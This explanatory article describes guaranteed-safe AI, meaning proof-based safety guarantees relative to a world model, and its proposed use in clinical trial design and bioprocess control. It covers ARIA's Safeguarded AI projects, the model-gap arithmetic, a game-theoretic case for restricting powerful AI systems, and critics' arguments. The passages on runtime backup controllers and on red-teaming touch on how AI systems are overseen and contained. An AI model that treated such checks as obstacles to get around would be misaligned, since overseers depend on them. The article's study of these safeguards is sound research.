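# The claimed value of guaranteed-safe AI for clinical trial design and biomanufacturing

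## What guaranteed-safe AI, clinical trials and bioprocesses are

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which developers deploy an AI system only if they have a checkable proof that it meets a stated safety requirement, relative to a stated model of the world. Its supporters mostly intend it for very capable future systems and critical infrastructure. Some of them, along with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, also propose that AI systems with such proofs could help design clinical trials, which test medicines on people, and run bioprocesses, which make medicines with living cells. Mistakes in either are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so companies hesitate to leave decisions to AI. Supporters expect proofs to remove much of the reason to hesitate. Critics answer that a proof is reliable in practice only if the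 model it relies on is accurate, and that models of human physiology are weak.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach. David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme on the subject, set out the programme's plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Both works build a guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

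The world model is a mathematical description of the system the AI acts on, including what is uncertain about it. It gives what may happen next, and what the sensors may then show, for any present state and any action. It need not describe everything. A model of a bioreactor, the vessel in which the cells grow, has to cover nutrients, oxygen and acidity, but not the weather. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the software's own outputs. An engineer could prove that a controller never runs a pump above a certain speed, but not that the cells survive. Because every later step depends on the model being true, Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit it, even where AI has helped to write it.

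The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The strongest verifiers rely on a certificate, a mathematical object that a simple program can check. Finding a certificate may take a powerful AI system and a lot of computing, but the checking program can be a few hundred lines long, so people can inspect it and don't have to understand or trust the system that found the certificate.

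Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and regard only levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom. At level 8, the developer can calculate how much of the range of possible situations the tests do not cover. Level 9 requires an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the model, and level 10 also requires a proof that a person can follow.

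In the formal definition, the policy π is the rule the AI system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range.

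Dalrymple offers a sample specification: the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. In lightly simplified symbols:

P( ∃v : Harmed(v, AI acts, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, AI does nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one possible combination of values for all the unknowns, such as a patient's genetic make-up or whether a sensor fails. For each ω, the calculation runs the world model twice, once with the AI acting and once with it idle. The symbol ∃v means "there is at least one person v", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A person counts only if they come to harm in the first run but not in the second.

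The formula limits the chance that anyone at all comes to harm, which is much stricter than limiting each person's risk. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance of at least one injury would be nearly 10%. But the formula doesn't count a patient whose disease would have worsened anyway, even if a better decision would have saved them, so it limits harm without requiring any benefit. Dalrymple's plan provides for separate specifications of how well the system does its task.

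Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a causal definition of harm, under which an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of well-being, when an alternative would have led to a better outcome. They present this definition only as a starting point, and someone has to choose the default for each application.

### What the guarantee depends on

World models represent uncertainty in two ways. Where the data allow, a model assigns probabilities, for example that 3% of patients lack a certain enzyme. Elsewhere it may give only a range of possibilities, without ranking them by likelihood. An engineer might know only that a cell line grows at between 0.02 and 0.04 per hour. The world model is then a family of models, one for each growth rate in the range, and the proof has to hold for all of them. To meet the sample specification, the risk must stay below 1 in 10,000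 at every one of these rates. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour the same way, listing a set of things people might do and checking the specification against each.

The guarantee holds only if some model in the family matches the real process. If the cells grow at 0.05 per hour, outside the assumed range, the proof is still mathematically valid but doesn't apply to the bioreactor. Engineers can widen the range to make this less likely, but a wider range makes the proof harder to find and may leave only policies too cautious to be useful.

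The model gap is the difference between the world model and the real system. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose an AI system adjusts a bioreactor every hour for 14 days, or 336 steps. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a flawless proof supports only about 71% confidence that the whole run is safe. Keeping the allowance for model error under 1 in 10,000 over the whole run would require ε to be below about 3 in 10 million. These figures are worst cases, since many model errors do no harm, but they show that a small chance of error at each step can add up to more risk than a strict specification allows.

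Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a calculation or program is correct, from validation, which checks that the model matches reality. For a satnav, verification would establish that the route on the screen is the fastest one on the stored map, and validation would establish that the map matches the roads. If a bridge closed last week and the map still shows it as open, a verified route may be impassable. A certificate is used for verification. No proof inside the model can detect the model gap, but measurements can, so both 2024 works recommend comparing incoming data with the model while the AI system runs.

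### A clinical trial, from protocol to analysis

A new medicine normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers look mainly at safety and dose in 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients over several months, according to the FDA, the US drug regulator. Phase 2 usually involves up to a few hundred patients and gives the first real indication of whether the medicine works. Phase 3 trials enrol hundreds or thousands of patients and supply most of the evidence for approval.

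Each trial follows a protocol, a document that specifies who enters the trial, what is done to them, what is measured and how the data are analysed. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out that funders, ethics committees, regulators and journals all rely on the protocol. This paper accompanies a guideline on what protocols should contain. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) revised the guideline in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* after finding that earlier protocols often left out key elements.

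In a phase 3 trial of a drug for high blood pressure, for example, the protocol specifies an endpoint, which is the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked, such as the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks. A computer assigns each patient at random to the drug or a placebo. Because of this randomisation, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, even in characteristics nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in the endpoint suggests that the drug caused it.

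Chance can still mislead, in two directions. The type I error rate is the probability that a trial declares an ineffective treatment effective, and researchers conventionally hold it to 5%. Power is the probability that a trial detects a treatment effect of a stated size, and they usually aim for 80% or 90%. These choices determine the sample size. For a comparison of two averages, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

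n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where δ is the effect the trial should be able to detect, σ is the spread of results between patients, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% type I error rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. If δ is 5 units of blood pressure and σ is 15, each group needs 142 patients for 80% power and 190 for 90%. If the true effect is only half as large, the trial needs four times as many.

The type I error rate depends mostly on the random assignment and the rule of analysis, and hardly at all on how the drug acts in the body. Power is less reliable because it depends on δ and σ, which researchers have to guess before the trial starts. Researchers also have to fix the rule of analysis early. If they test the data at five evenly spaced points and declare success the first time the result passes the usual 5% threshold, the type I error rate rises to about 14%.

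Trial plans often change after approval. UK rules call a change a substantial amendment if it is likely to significantly affect participants' safety or the trial's scientific value. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* summarises two studies by Getz and colleagues, which found that 57% and 58.8% of the multinational commercial trials they examined had at least one amendment. New safety information was the most common reason, and changes to the description of the trial population, including who may enter, were the most common type. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* reports that the UK's Health Research Authority reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/2022. Many of those amendments will have belonged to studies approved in earlier years, so the two figures do not give a rate per study.

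### A bioprocess, from cell culture to released batch

A bioprocess uses living cells or their products to make a medicine, usually in a bioreactor, and then purifies it. Typical products include monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins that bind to one chosen target in the body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for projects that would apply guaranteed-safe AI, gives these antibodies as an example of what an AI-tuned bioreactor could make.

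Production starts with a frozen vial of cells, commonly hamster cells that carry the gene for the antibody. Staff thaw the cells and grow them in increasingly large vessels until there are enough for the production bioreactor, a stirred tank that may hold more than 10,000 litres. Over about two weeks, the cells multiply and release antibody into the surrounding liquid while operators add nutrients.

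Sensors in the tank track temperature, acidity and dissolved oxygen continuously, and automatic controllers hold each near a set value by changing the heating, the gas flow or the supply of acid and alkali. Operators also draw samples, often once a day, to count living cells and to measure sugar, waste products and antibody. The properties that matter most to the patient are harder to track. They include the sugar chains attached to each antibody molecule, which can alter its effect, and the share of molecules that have clumped, which can provoke an immune reaction. Laboratories usually measure these properties later, from samples, so a system that adjusts the culture as it grows needs a model to estimate them.

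After the culture ends, staff filter out the cells, purify the antibody in a series of columns, inactivate and remove any viruses, and concentrate the product. Laboratories then test the batch's critical quality attributes, the measurable properties that must stay within limits for a medicine to be safe and effective. These include sugar chains, clumping, potency and leftover hamster protein. Quality staff, who work independently of production, review the test results and the batch's production record, then release or reject the batch.

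A batch may fail because bacteria or viruses have contaminated it, or because an attribute lies outside its limits. Quality staff may also reject a batch that passed every test if the process departed from the approved procedure and nobody can show that the departure did no damage. Tests cover only a few samples and known problems, so manufacturers and regulators rely heavily on the process itself.

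### Advice and control

The proposals for the drug industry involve either advising the people who design a trial or controlling a process in real time. Clinical Trials Arena reports that Lindus Health, a company that runs clinical trials, and computer scientists at the University of Oxford planned an ARIA-funded system of the first kind, which would give trial researchers recommendations together with a safety assurance. People then have weeks to question the advice, and an ethics committee and a regulator examine the protocol before any patient enrols. However, a bad recommendation that they miss may not be discovered until the trial ends years later.

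An AI system that runs a bioreactor might change the feed every few minutes, without anyone approving each change. Either its proof must cover every condition the culture could reach, or the software must check its actions as it runs. Dalrymple describes a version of the second approach, in which a verifier must show before each action that a simple backup controller could still return the process to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over.

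The sample specification also means something different in each setting. For a bioreactor, the sensible comparison for "the AI does nothing" is the manufacturer's existing recipe, since the cells would die if nobody fed them. For a trial, the phrase could mean the protocol that the researchers would have written unaided, or no trial at all, and who counts as harmed depends heavily on which comparison is used.

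ARIA's call also lists the "dynamic optimisation of clinical trials", which suggests something between the two tasks. In an adaptive trial, researchers change doses, group sizes or patients' chances of assignment to each group as results arrive, under rules set in advance in the protocol. These decisions are typically weeks or months apart and a committee can review them, so the AI would still mostly be advising. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the programme's plan, keeps the distinction between certified advice and automatic control. It places both clinical trials and the tuning of bioreactors under scientific modelling, where the stated aim is to make models easier to audit and use, not to achieve certified autonomy.

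## The case for: proofs would let drug companies trust AI with costly decisions

The commercial case for guaranteed-safe AI is that decisions in drug development and manufacturing are so expensive that even modest improvements would pay off financially, if proofs persuade companies to rely on AI for these decisions. ARIA built a £59 million programme partly on this argument and funded three projects on medicines. In 2026 it shifted the programme's applications work towards cybersecurity.

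### Why a proof might change a company's mind

When it announced its ARIA-funded project, Lindus Health (2025) described clinical trial planning as fragmented and inefficient, with avoidable errors and wasted historical data. AI could use those data, but current systems sometimes invent facts or give biased advice, and clinical researchers have been reluctant to adopt them. Lindus Health expects mathematically proven safeguards to overcome that reluctance, so that trials take less time to set up and cost less.

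Dei Vilkinsons, chief executive of HASH, a software start-up that also received ARIA funding, made a similar point in an interview, ARIA's *HASH* (2026). He said that it is a little embarrassing if a sales tool gets one name in a hundred wrong, but that 99% accuracy isn't good enough for developing drugs or getting them to a hospital before its supply runs out.

A made-up example shows why a company might pay for a proof. Suppose an AI system adjusts a bioreactor's recipe and saves £20,000 per batch, while a ruined batch costs £2 million. The company gains only if the AI ruins fewer than 1 batch in 100. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, the company would need about 300 consecutive batches without an AI-caused failure, which would take six years at a plant that makes 50 batches a year. A proof could show that the failure rate is below this limit before the AI runs its first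 batch. The company would still have to show that the world model was accurate, but it might do so with measurements from ordinary production, without putting the AI in charge.

Dalrymple criticises the two usual ways of testing advanced AI more generally. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to the system and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Either method can reveal a problem, but finding none gives little assurance about situations that nobody tried. A trial-design tool might give no dangerous advice on 200 past protocols, yet give some for a combination of disease and dosing schedule that none of them contained. Dalrymple wants a limit on risk that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family, and expects it to allow AI to be used where reliability matters most. Entertainment, advertising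 and sales need such a limit less because they can tolerate errors.

### Earning enough to make restraint acceptable

Medicines were a small part of Dalrymple's plan to persuade the world's AI developers to use their most powerful systems only inside arrangements with quantitative guarantees. The restriction would last until such arrangements could defend humanity against dangerous AI, ideally within 15 years. Developers would lose income in the meantime, so Dalrymple set out to show that the restricted systems could still earn more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value.

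The reasoning is based on a simple game between two developers, who each accept or refuse the restriction. Winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to everybody. Dalrymple assumes that unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident and restricted AI a 0.6% chance. A developer who accepts the restriction alone has a 5% chance of winning, and a developer who loses to an unrestricted rival keeps 10% of the value.

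The restriction also reduces the value of success, to a fraction

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where T is the number of years the restriction lasts, α₀ is the share of normal earnings that developers keep during those years, and γ is a discount factor that makes later income worth about 5% less for each year of delay. In Dalrymple's hoped-for outcome, T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%, so α is about 66%. Each developer's expected payoff is then:

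| Developer's own choice | The other accepts | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the restriction | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Refuse it | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does better by accepting if it expects the other to accept, and by refusing if it expects a refusal. Mutual acceptance and mutual refusal are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone. Commercial success could help make an agreement stable once each side trusted the other to keep it, but it wouldn't force anyone to cooperate.

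Under the same equations, an agreement to a ten-year restriction is stable even if the restricted systems earn nothing, because most of the value comes later. Earnings start to matter when the restriction lasts more than about 13 years. The required share is then about 4% for 14 years, 9% for 15 years and 23% for 20 years. The result depends even more on the assumed 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident value and did not estimate from evidence. If that chance were below about 34%, with everything else unchanged, a developer would gain by breaking the ten-year agreement.

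An application worth a few hundred million pounds a year would contribute very little towards 5% of the value of all AI. Dalrymple valued it as a demonstration that a real organisation would choose a guaranteed system and profit from it. Other industries might then do the same.

### Choosing where to try it

The 2024 programme had three parts, and Dalrymple aimed each at an objection. The first would build modelling and proof tools, to answer the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second would train AI systems that provably meet a specification, to answer the claim that such systems could never be economically competitive. The third would fund applications, to answer the claim that companies would adopt ordinary AI instead.

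For an early demonstration, Dalrymple looked for applications that would probably meet seven criteria:

- **Scalability.** The problem comes in versions of increasing size, from almost trivial to well beyond current methods.
- **Known in principle.** Scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should come mainly from the number of moving parts.
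- **Predictable in principle.** Small differences in the starting conditions don't swamp the outcome.
- **Need for high trust.** Unreliability is a serious barrier to using AI, and guarantees could directly address it.
- **No bias, or a plan to deal with it.** Developers have no reason to expect systematic bias in the data or AI models, or know how they will stop the new system from amplifying it.
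- **Large-scale relevance.** Mastering the problem could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- **An existing baseline.** People already handle the problem somehow, perhaps roughly or at high cost, so researchers can measure any improvement.

Trial design and bioreactor control both plausibly need high trust, and both have a baseline, since statisticians already calculate sample sizes and manufacturers already have recipes. Critics mostly dispute whether human biology is known and predictable enough, and on both points the case is stronger for bioreactors. Dalrymple included clinical trials among the possible applications from the start, and ARIA's August 2024 call for projects added bioreactors that produce vaccines and drugs.

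That call also changed the financial criterion from hundreds of millions of pounds a year to a total value of billions. The two are compatible, because a steady benefit of £200 million a year, discounted at 5%, has a present value of £4 billion. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration by the end of the programme, in at least one narrow field, of AI improving both the performance and robustness of existing operations. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions, although the demonstration didn't. ARIA's most ambitious target was for an operator to be using such a system in practice by 2028.

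Neither the 2024 plan nor its 2026 revision includes a calculation of what better trial design would be worth. The amounts are thresholds for choosing applications, and evidence on potential savings must come from other sources.

### The trial-design and manufacturing projects

ARIA planned to fund applications in two phases, according to the August 2024 call. In the first, about ten teams would share £5.4 million to study customers' needs, find data, and write world models and specifications largely by hand. They would not have to deliver a certified AI system. Two to four teams would then share about £8 million more to build a proof of concept and a deployable product.

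In April 2025, Lindus Health announced "Transforming clinical trial design using safe and reliable AI", a project with Nobuko Yoshida's research group in Oxford's computer science department. The announcement contains no world model or safety specification for the planned advisory system, so it is unclear whether the guarantee would concern patients' health, the statistical properties of the trial or only the consistency of the protocol. Of these, only a guarantee about patients' health requires a model of how patients respond to the drug.

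Yoshida also held an ARIA grant for theoretical work on "probabilistic protocol specification", which ARIA lists as closed. A protocol here is a set of rules for how computer processes exchange messages, not a plan for a trial. No technical results from the trial-design project are public, so outsiders can't check whether the system shortens planning or prevents errors.

The University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca, a large pharmaceutical company, are working on a biopharmaceutical manufacturing project. University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3*, the project's public record, lists it as running from 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027. The end date is 20 months later than the limit ARIA originally set for first-phase projects, and the record contains no explanation. Mirco Giacobbe, a Birmingham researcher, holds a separate ARIA grant for relevant mathematical work on supermartingale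 certificates, which can put an upper limit on the probability that a random process ever reaches an unsafe state.

This project is the closest of the three to automatic control of a bioprocess, and AstraZeneca could supply the production data and engineering knowledge that a realistic world model needs. But here too, the partners have published no technical results, such as a model of a bioreactor, a certificate or a comparison with an existing controller.

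### HASH's models of the medicine supply chain

HASH's project covers the supply chains of biological medicines, from raw materials and production to delivery. In 2025 its staff held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. They also compiled a library of supply-chain processes and worked with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers to model them mathematically. HASH described this work in *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, which ARIA published.

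The models use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places when certain events occur. A token might represent a batch of medicine that moves from "awaiting tests" to "released" when quality staff approve it. HASH uses a more elaborate version in which tokens also carry data, such as a continuously changing temperature, and events can happen at random times. The project's announcement, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, points to decades of theory on deriving Petri nets from data and verifying their properties.

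HASH has released Petrinaut, an open-source library for building these models. Vilkinsons reports that the company's commercial platform now uses it for supply-chain modelling and optimisation. Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs* (2026), an article from the ARIA programme, demonstrates the method on an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. Unlike the other two projects, HASH has public technical output, but that output consists of modelling tools. No certificate for a medicine supply chain and no results from pilots with drug companies are public.

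HASH's report proposes six uses, including rerouting shipments before they get too warm and responding to sudden shortages. The one closest to bioprocessing is the "golden batch", a production profile that manufacturers use as the model for later batches. It addresses technology transfer, when a company moves a process from the laboratory to full-scale production. A large tank heats and mixes its contents differently from a small one, so engineers adjust the recipe by trial and error, and early batches are more likely to have poor yield or quality.

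HASH's proposed system would learn from earlier transfers and recommend ranges for settings such as mixing time, stirring speed and temperature. Its world model would describe the ingredients, the equipment and the expected results under different conditions, with mechanistic models of properties such as heat transfer. A safety layer would reject any recommendation that broke a limit on temperature, heating rate, pressure or stirring speed, directly or in simulation. Those limits are relatively easy to specify, but showing that the finished medicine will also have the right critical quality attributes requires a model of how the settings affect the product.

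HASH cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that golden-batch methods raise yield by 10% and cut batch rejections by 30%, so a plant that rejects 5 batches in 100 would then reject 3.5. But the estimate covers golden-batch methods in general, which companies can use without any proof. The value of the guarantee would be whatever a company gained by giving AI more freedom than it otherwise would, and HASH offers no figure for that. HASH also cites an estimate that the industry loses more than $35 billion a year when products get too warm or too cold during shipping. That loss is an upper limit on the savings, and ordinary sensors and forecasts could achieve some of them without a proof.

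### What the interviews show about distrust

HASH's interviews are the best public evidence on whether distrust is the barrier, and they only partly support the argument. Companies' attitudes to AI varied widely. Some wanted supply chains that could detect and correct disruptions with very little human help, while others used AI only for tasks such as drafting minutes. Large companies were not consistently more ambitious than small ones.

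Many interviewees said that they couldn't see the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations, and regarded this as a major barrier where patients might be affected. Even when a system had a low error rate, users often repeated its analysis by hand before acting on it. If checking a recommendation takes as long as working it out, the system saves no time. A certificate could help if planners were willing to rely on it instead of checking by hand. However, it would show only that the recommendation met the specification in the world model, not why it was a good choice, so it might not satisfy people who want to understand the reasoning.

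Lack of access to data was the most consistent barrier to pilot projects. Some manufacturing equipment stores its data only locally, some uses would need new sensors, and suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share their records. Much of the knowledge behind important decisions is unwritten and known only to experienced employees. A proof can't make up for missing data, and guaranteed-safe AI may need more information than ordinary AI, because someone has to build and validate an explicit world model as well as train the system. HASH has generated synthetic data to develop prototypes, but accepts that it needs companies' real data to validate a product for them.

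In BioPharm International's *Why Data Quality, Not Regulation, Is the True Barrier to AI* (2025), Toni Manzano also named poor data quality as a main obstacle. Manzano is a co-founder of Aizon, which supplies AI to drug manufacturers. Aizon and HASH both have a commercial interest in this diagnosis because they sell software that organises or analyses industrial data. HASH doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. It spoke to supply-chain staff, so its findings provide little evidence about whether distrust holds back the people who design trials.

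Many interviewees did not want full automation in the near term and preferred to check, approve and modify AI decisions before they took effect. HASH therefore recommends that companies first combine their data and document how they make decisions, then add monitoring, prediction and advice, and automate suitable decisions only once they trust the system. But it argues that human checks will not be enough if AI is to act at great speed or scale. In *Agentic AI and the human element*, Kalvaci, a software engineer at Lindus Health, supports human oversight at every critical decision in a trial, so even a company developing guaranteed advice sees a continuing role for people.

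Planners also told HASH that they routinely correct their existing software for things it leaves out, such as expected tariffs or the Covid-19 pandemic's distortion of forecasts. HASH sees this as a reason to build models that experts can revise. These corrections also illustrate the model gap, since a new tariff could turn a certified recommendation into a poor one.

### ARIA's change of course

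In 2025 ARIA dropped the second part of the original programme, which was to train AI systems for the task. ARIA had invited applications for a single £18 million award by 1 October, but abandoned the selection close to that date. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview that ARIA published in late November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire many of the needed abilities without a specialised project. ARIA moved the money into the modelling and proof tools, and widened their intended use from physical systems to software, hardware and teams of AI agents.

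In 2026, ARIA made a second decision that affected medicines more directly. It cancelled the planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, which could have taken a trial-design or bioreactor project from preparation to a working product. According to ARIA's programme page, existing first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few unnamed teams that have made exceptional progress. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, and on its funding page it now invites only cybersecurity proposals.

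ARIA's explanation is about the pace of AI, not any failure in the medical projects. It had started the applications work partly to show a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense if developers might withhold high-risk models from the public, but they released them openly. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on guaranteed systems has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI, beginning with secure software. ARIA therefore has less strategic reason to show that restricted AI could earn enough, but drug companies have as much reason as before to want reliable AI.

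Ammann names clinical trial design among the fields where AI with quantitative assurances could bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. But the plan's appendix puts trials and bioreactors under scientific modelling, alongside climate prediction and epidemiology, so they fall outside its aim of certified autonomy. Ammann expects that researchers in such fields may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. For a trial, they might confirm that every part of a simulation assumes the same dropout rate, without proving that patients will drop out at that rate.

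Ammann puts vaccine and drug supply chains in a different group, operational decision support, with energy and transport planning. For these applications, the plan still includes recommendations with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. This classification favours HASH's work over the original hopes for trials and bioreactors, perhaps because stock levels and delivery times are easier to model than living cells or patients.

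The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications that year. HASH planned to begin pilots with multinational companies in 2026. By June its founders were also looking for partners in chemicals, defence and food production, they told ARIA in an interview.

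## The case against: human physiology is too poorly modelled

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that a proof about patients is only as reliable as the model of the human body behind it, and that current models are not reliable enough. Most of the argument comes from two critiques of the general approach. Andrew Dickson published the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in 2024. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Neither discusses clinical trials. They mostly consider whether proofs could prevent disasters, such as someone using AI to make a dangerous virus. But their reasoning carries over to medicine:

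1. A certificate holds only relative to its world model.
2. A guarantee about patients therefore needs a world model of how people respond to the drug, even if few or no people have taken it.
3. No such model is accurate enough.
4. So a certificate for a trial design gives little assurance about what will happen to the patients.

Supporters, including Nora Ammann in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), accept the first step. Dickson illustrates it with the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers proved that bugs would not crash its onboard software, but proved nothing about the landing itself. Hatfield-Dodds complains that the approach only moves the problem, because developers still have to convince people that the world model matches the world, and would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

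The second step depends on what the guarantee covers. Some useful properties of a trial don't depend on physiology, as the next section explains. But Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that anyone comes to harm, and nobody can calculate that without assumptions about what the drug does to people. Researchers run trials to find this out, and they would hardly need them if they had a model good enough to certify the results. This is less of a problem for safety than for benefit, because researchers sometimes know enough about a drug to limit its dangers long before they know whether it works.

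Dickson sets an unreasonably high standard for the third step. Dickson says that predicting precisely how a new virus affects someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that a safety guarantee doesn't need that much precision. Structural engineers don't simulate a bridge atom by atom, and doctors don't simulate a patient's cells before they prescribe penicillin. A fairer test is how well the simpler models that drug developers use have predicted what happens to patients.

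Only some of the questions in clinical trials meet Dalrymple's "known in principle" criterion, which requires both shared understanding and adequate measurements. How quickly the liver breaks down a drug mostly meets it, because scientists know the main enzymes and can measure the drug in the blood within hours. Whether a new drug will slow Alzheimer's disease meets neither requirement, because researchers still disagree about the cause of the disease and can't keep taking samples of a living patient's brain. Most trials involve questions of both kinds, so clinical trials as a category can't be said to meet or fail the criterion.

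### How doubt about the model outweighs the proof

Let c be the risk of harm that the certificate allows, and p the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters for safety. If the model is right, the risk is at most c. If it is wrong, the certificate gives no limit, so the worst case is that harm is certain. The overall risk is therefore at most

(1 − p)c + p

If the certified risk is 1 in 10,000 and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, the upper bound on the overall risk is 5.01%. A proof 100 times tighter would reduce that bound only to 5.00%.

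| Chance that the model is wrong | Certified risk 1 in 1,000 | Certified risk 1 in 10,000 | Certified risk 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.10% | 1.01% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

Dickson says supporters promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected in a comment on the essay that a specification may allow a small probability of harm. That is correct, but the calculation already assumes such a specification, and doubt about the model still has the largest effect on the result.

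The 5% is an upper limit, and the actual risk could be much lower. If only one in ten such errors would hurt somebody, the limit would fall to about 0.5%. But the developer would need evidence for that fraction from a source other than the certificate.

The proof still has value. Suppose an uncertified AI system would produce a harmful design 3% of the time even with a perfect model. The overall limit without a certificate would be about 7.9%, and the proof removes more than a third of that. Reducing the limit much further would require a better model.

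To bring the overall limit down to 1 in 1,000 with the same certificate, the chance of a serious model error would have to be below about 0.09%. To be 95% confident of that from a track record alone, developers would need about 3,300 comparable models in a row without a serious error. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so building that record would take more than 60 years even with one model per approved drug.

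### How often new drugs disappoint

Trial results give a rough idea of how well anyone can predict a drug's effects. Before a drug enters a trial phase, its developer has studied it in the laboratory, usually in animals and often in people, and thinks it promising enough to pay for the trial.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47% of drug programmes succeeded in phase 1, 28% in phase 2 and 55% in phase 3, and regulators approved 92% of those that applied. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval. The figures cover 10,954 programmes, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which reports that the chance of approval ranged from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for drugs for blood disorders.

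Other methods and periods give different rates. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, studied more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015 and put the chance of approval at about 14%. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined 25 publications and found an average failure rate of about 91% in the 2010s, almost the same as in the 1960s. The average fell to about 80% in the 1980s, although the early studies were small. AstraZeneca did better than its contemporaries between 2012 and 2016, when 78% of its 102 candidates failed.

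Many drugs fail because they don't work well enough. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 new treatments that reached phase 3, the last and most expensive stage. Of these, 54% failed, and 57% of the failures were due to inadequate efficacy. So about three in ten of the treatments proved insufficiently effective in phase 3, usually after encouraging results in earlier patients.

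Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures across all phases to biological causes, which include efficacy, safety and how the body handles the drug. Their estimate is an unweighted average of overlapping datasets, and several of them work for organisations that promote or sell alternatives to animal testing. Groenen argued in a letter that company decisions and industry economics explain much of the failure rate. Their published response, *Six decades of evidence*, maintains that biological causes predominate but denies that there is a single explanation. A drug can also fail on efficacy because the company chose the wrong dose or the wrong patients, so not every such failure reflects ignorance of the disease.

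Developers' forecasts can be unbiased even when most trials fail. A company that expects 28% of its phase 2 trials to succeed, and sees 28% succeed, has judged its chances accurately. It may still be right to run the trials, because one success can pay for several failures. But such a forecast is much too uncertain to support a certificate that a particular drug will help patients.

### How accurate models of the body are

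Developers know most about how a drug moves through the body. A physiologically based model divides the body into organs connected by the bloodstream and keeps account of the drug in each one. For an organ that doesn't break the drug down, the basic equation is

V dC/dt = Q(C_in − C/K)

where V is the organ's volume, Q is the blood flow through it, C is the concentration of the drug in the organ, and C_in is the concentration in the arriving blood. K measures how strongly the drug prefers the tissue to the blood. The liver and kidneys need an extra term for the drug that they remove. Volumes and blood flows are well known, while K and the rate of removal have to be estimated for each new drug, usually from laboratory and animal experiments.

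Poulin, Jones and colleagues (2011) tested this method for an American industry association by comparing predicted drug concentrations in human blood with measured ones, using data on drugs whose identities the companies had concealed. For drugs injected into a vein, up to 69% of the simulations were of medium or high accuracy. For drugs taken by mouth, which must also dissolve, cross the gut wall and survive a first pass through the liver, only 23% were. The simulations generally underestimated patients' exposure to the drug, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Methods have improved since 2011, so these figures do not describe the best current models.

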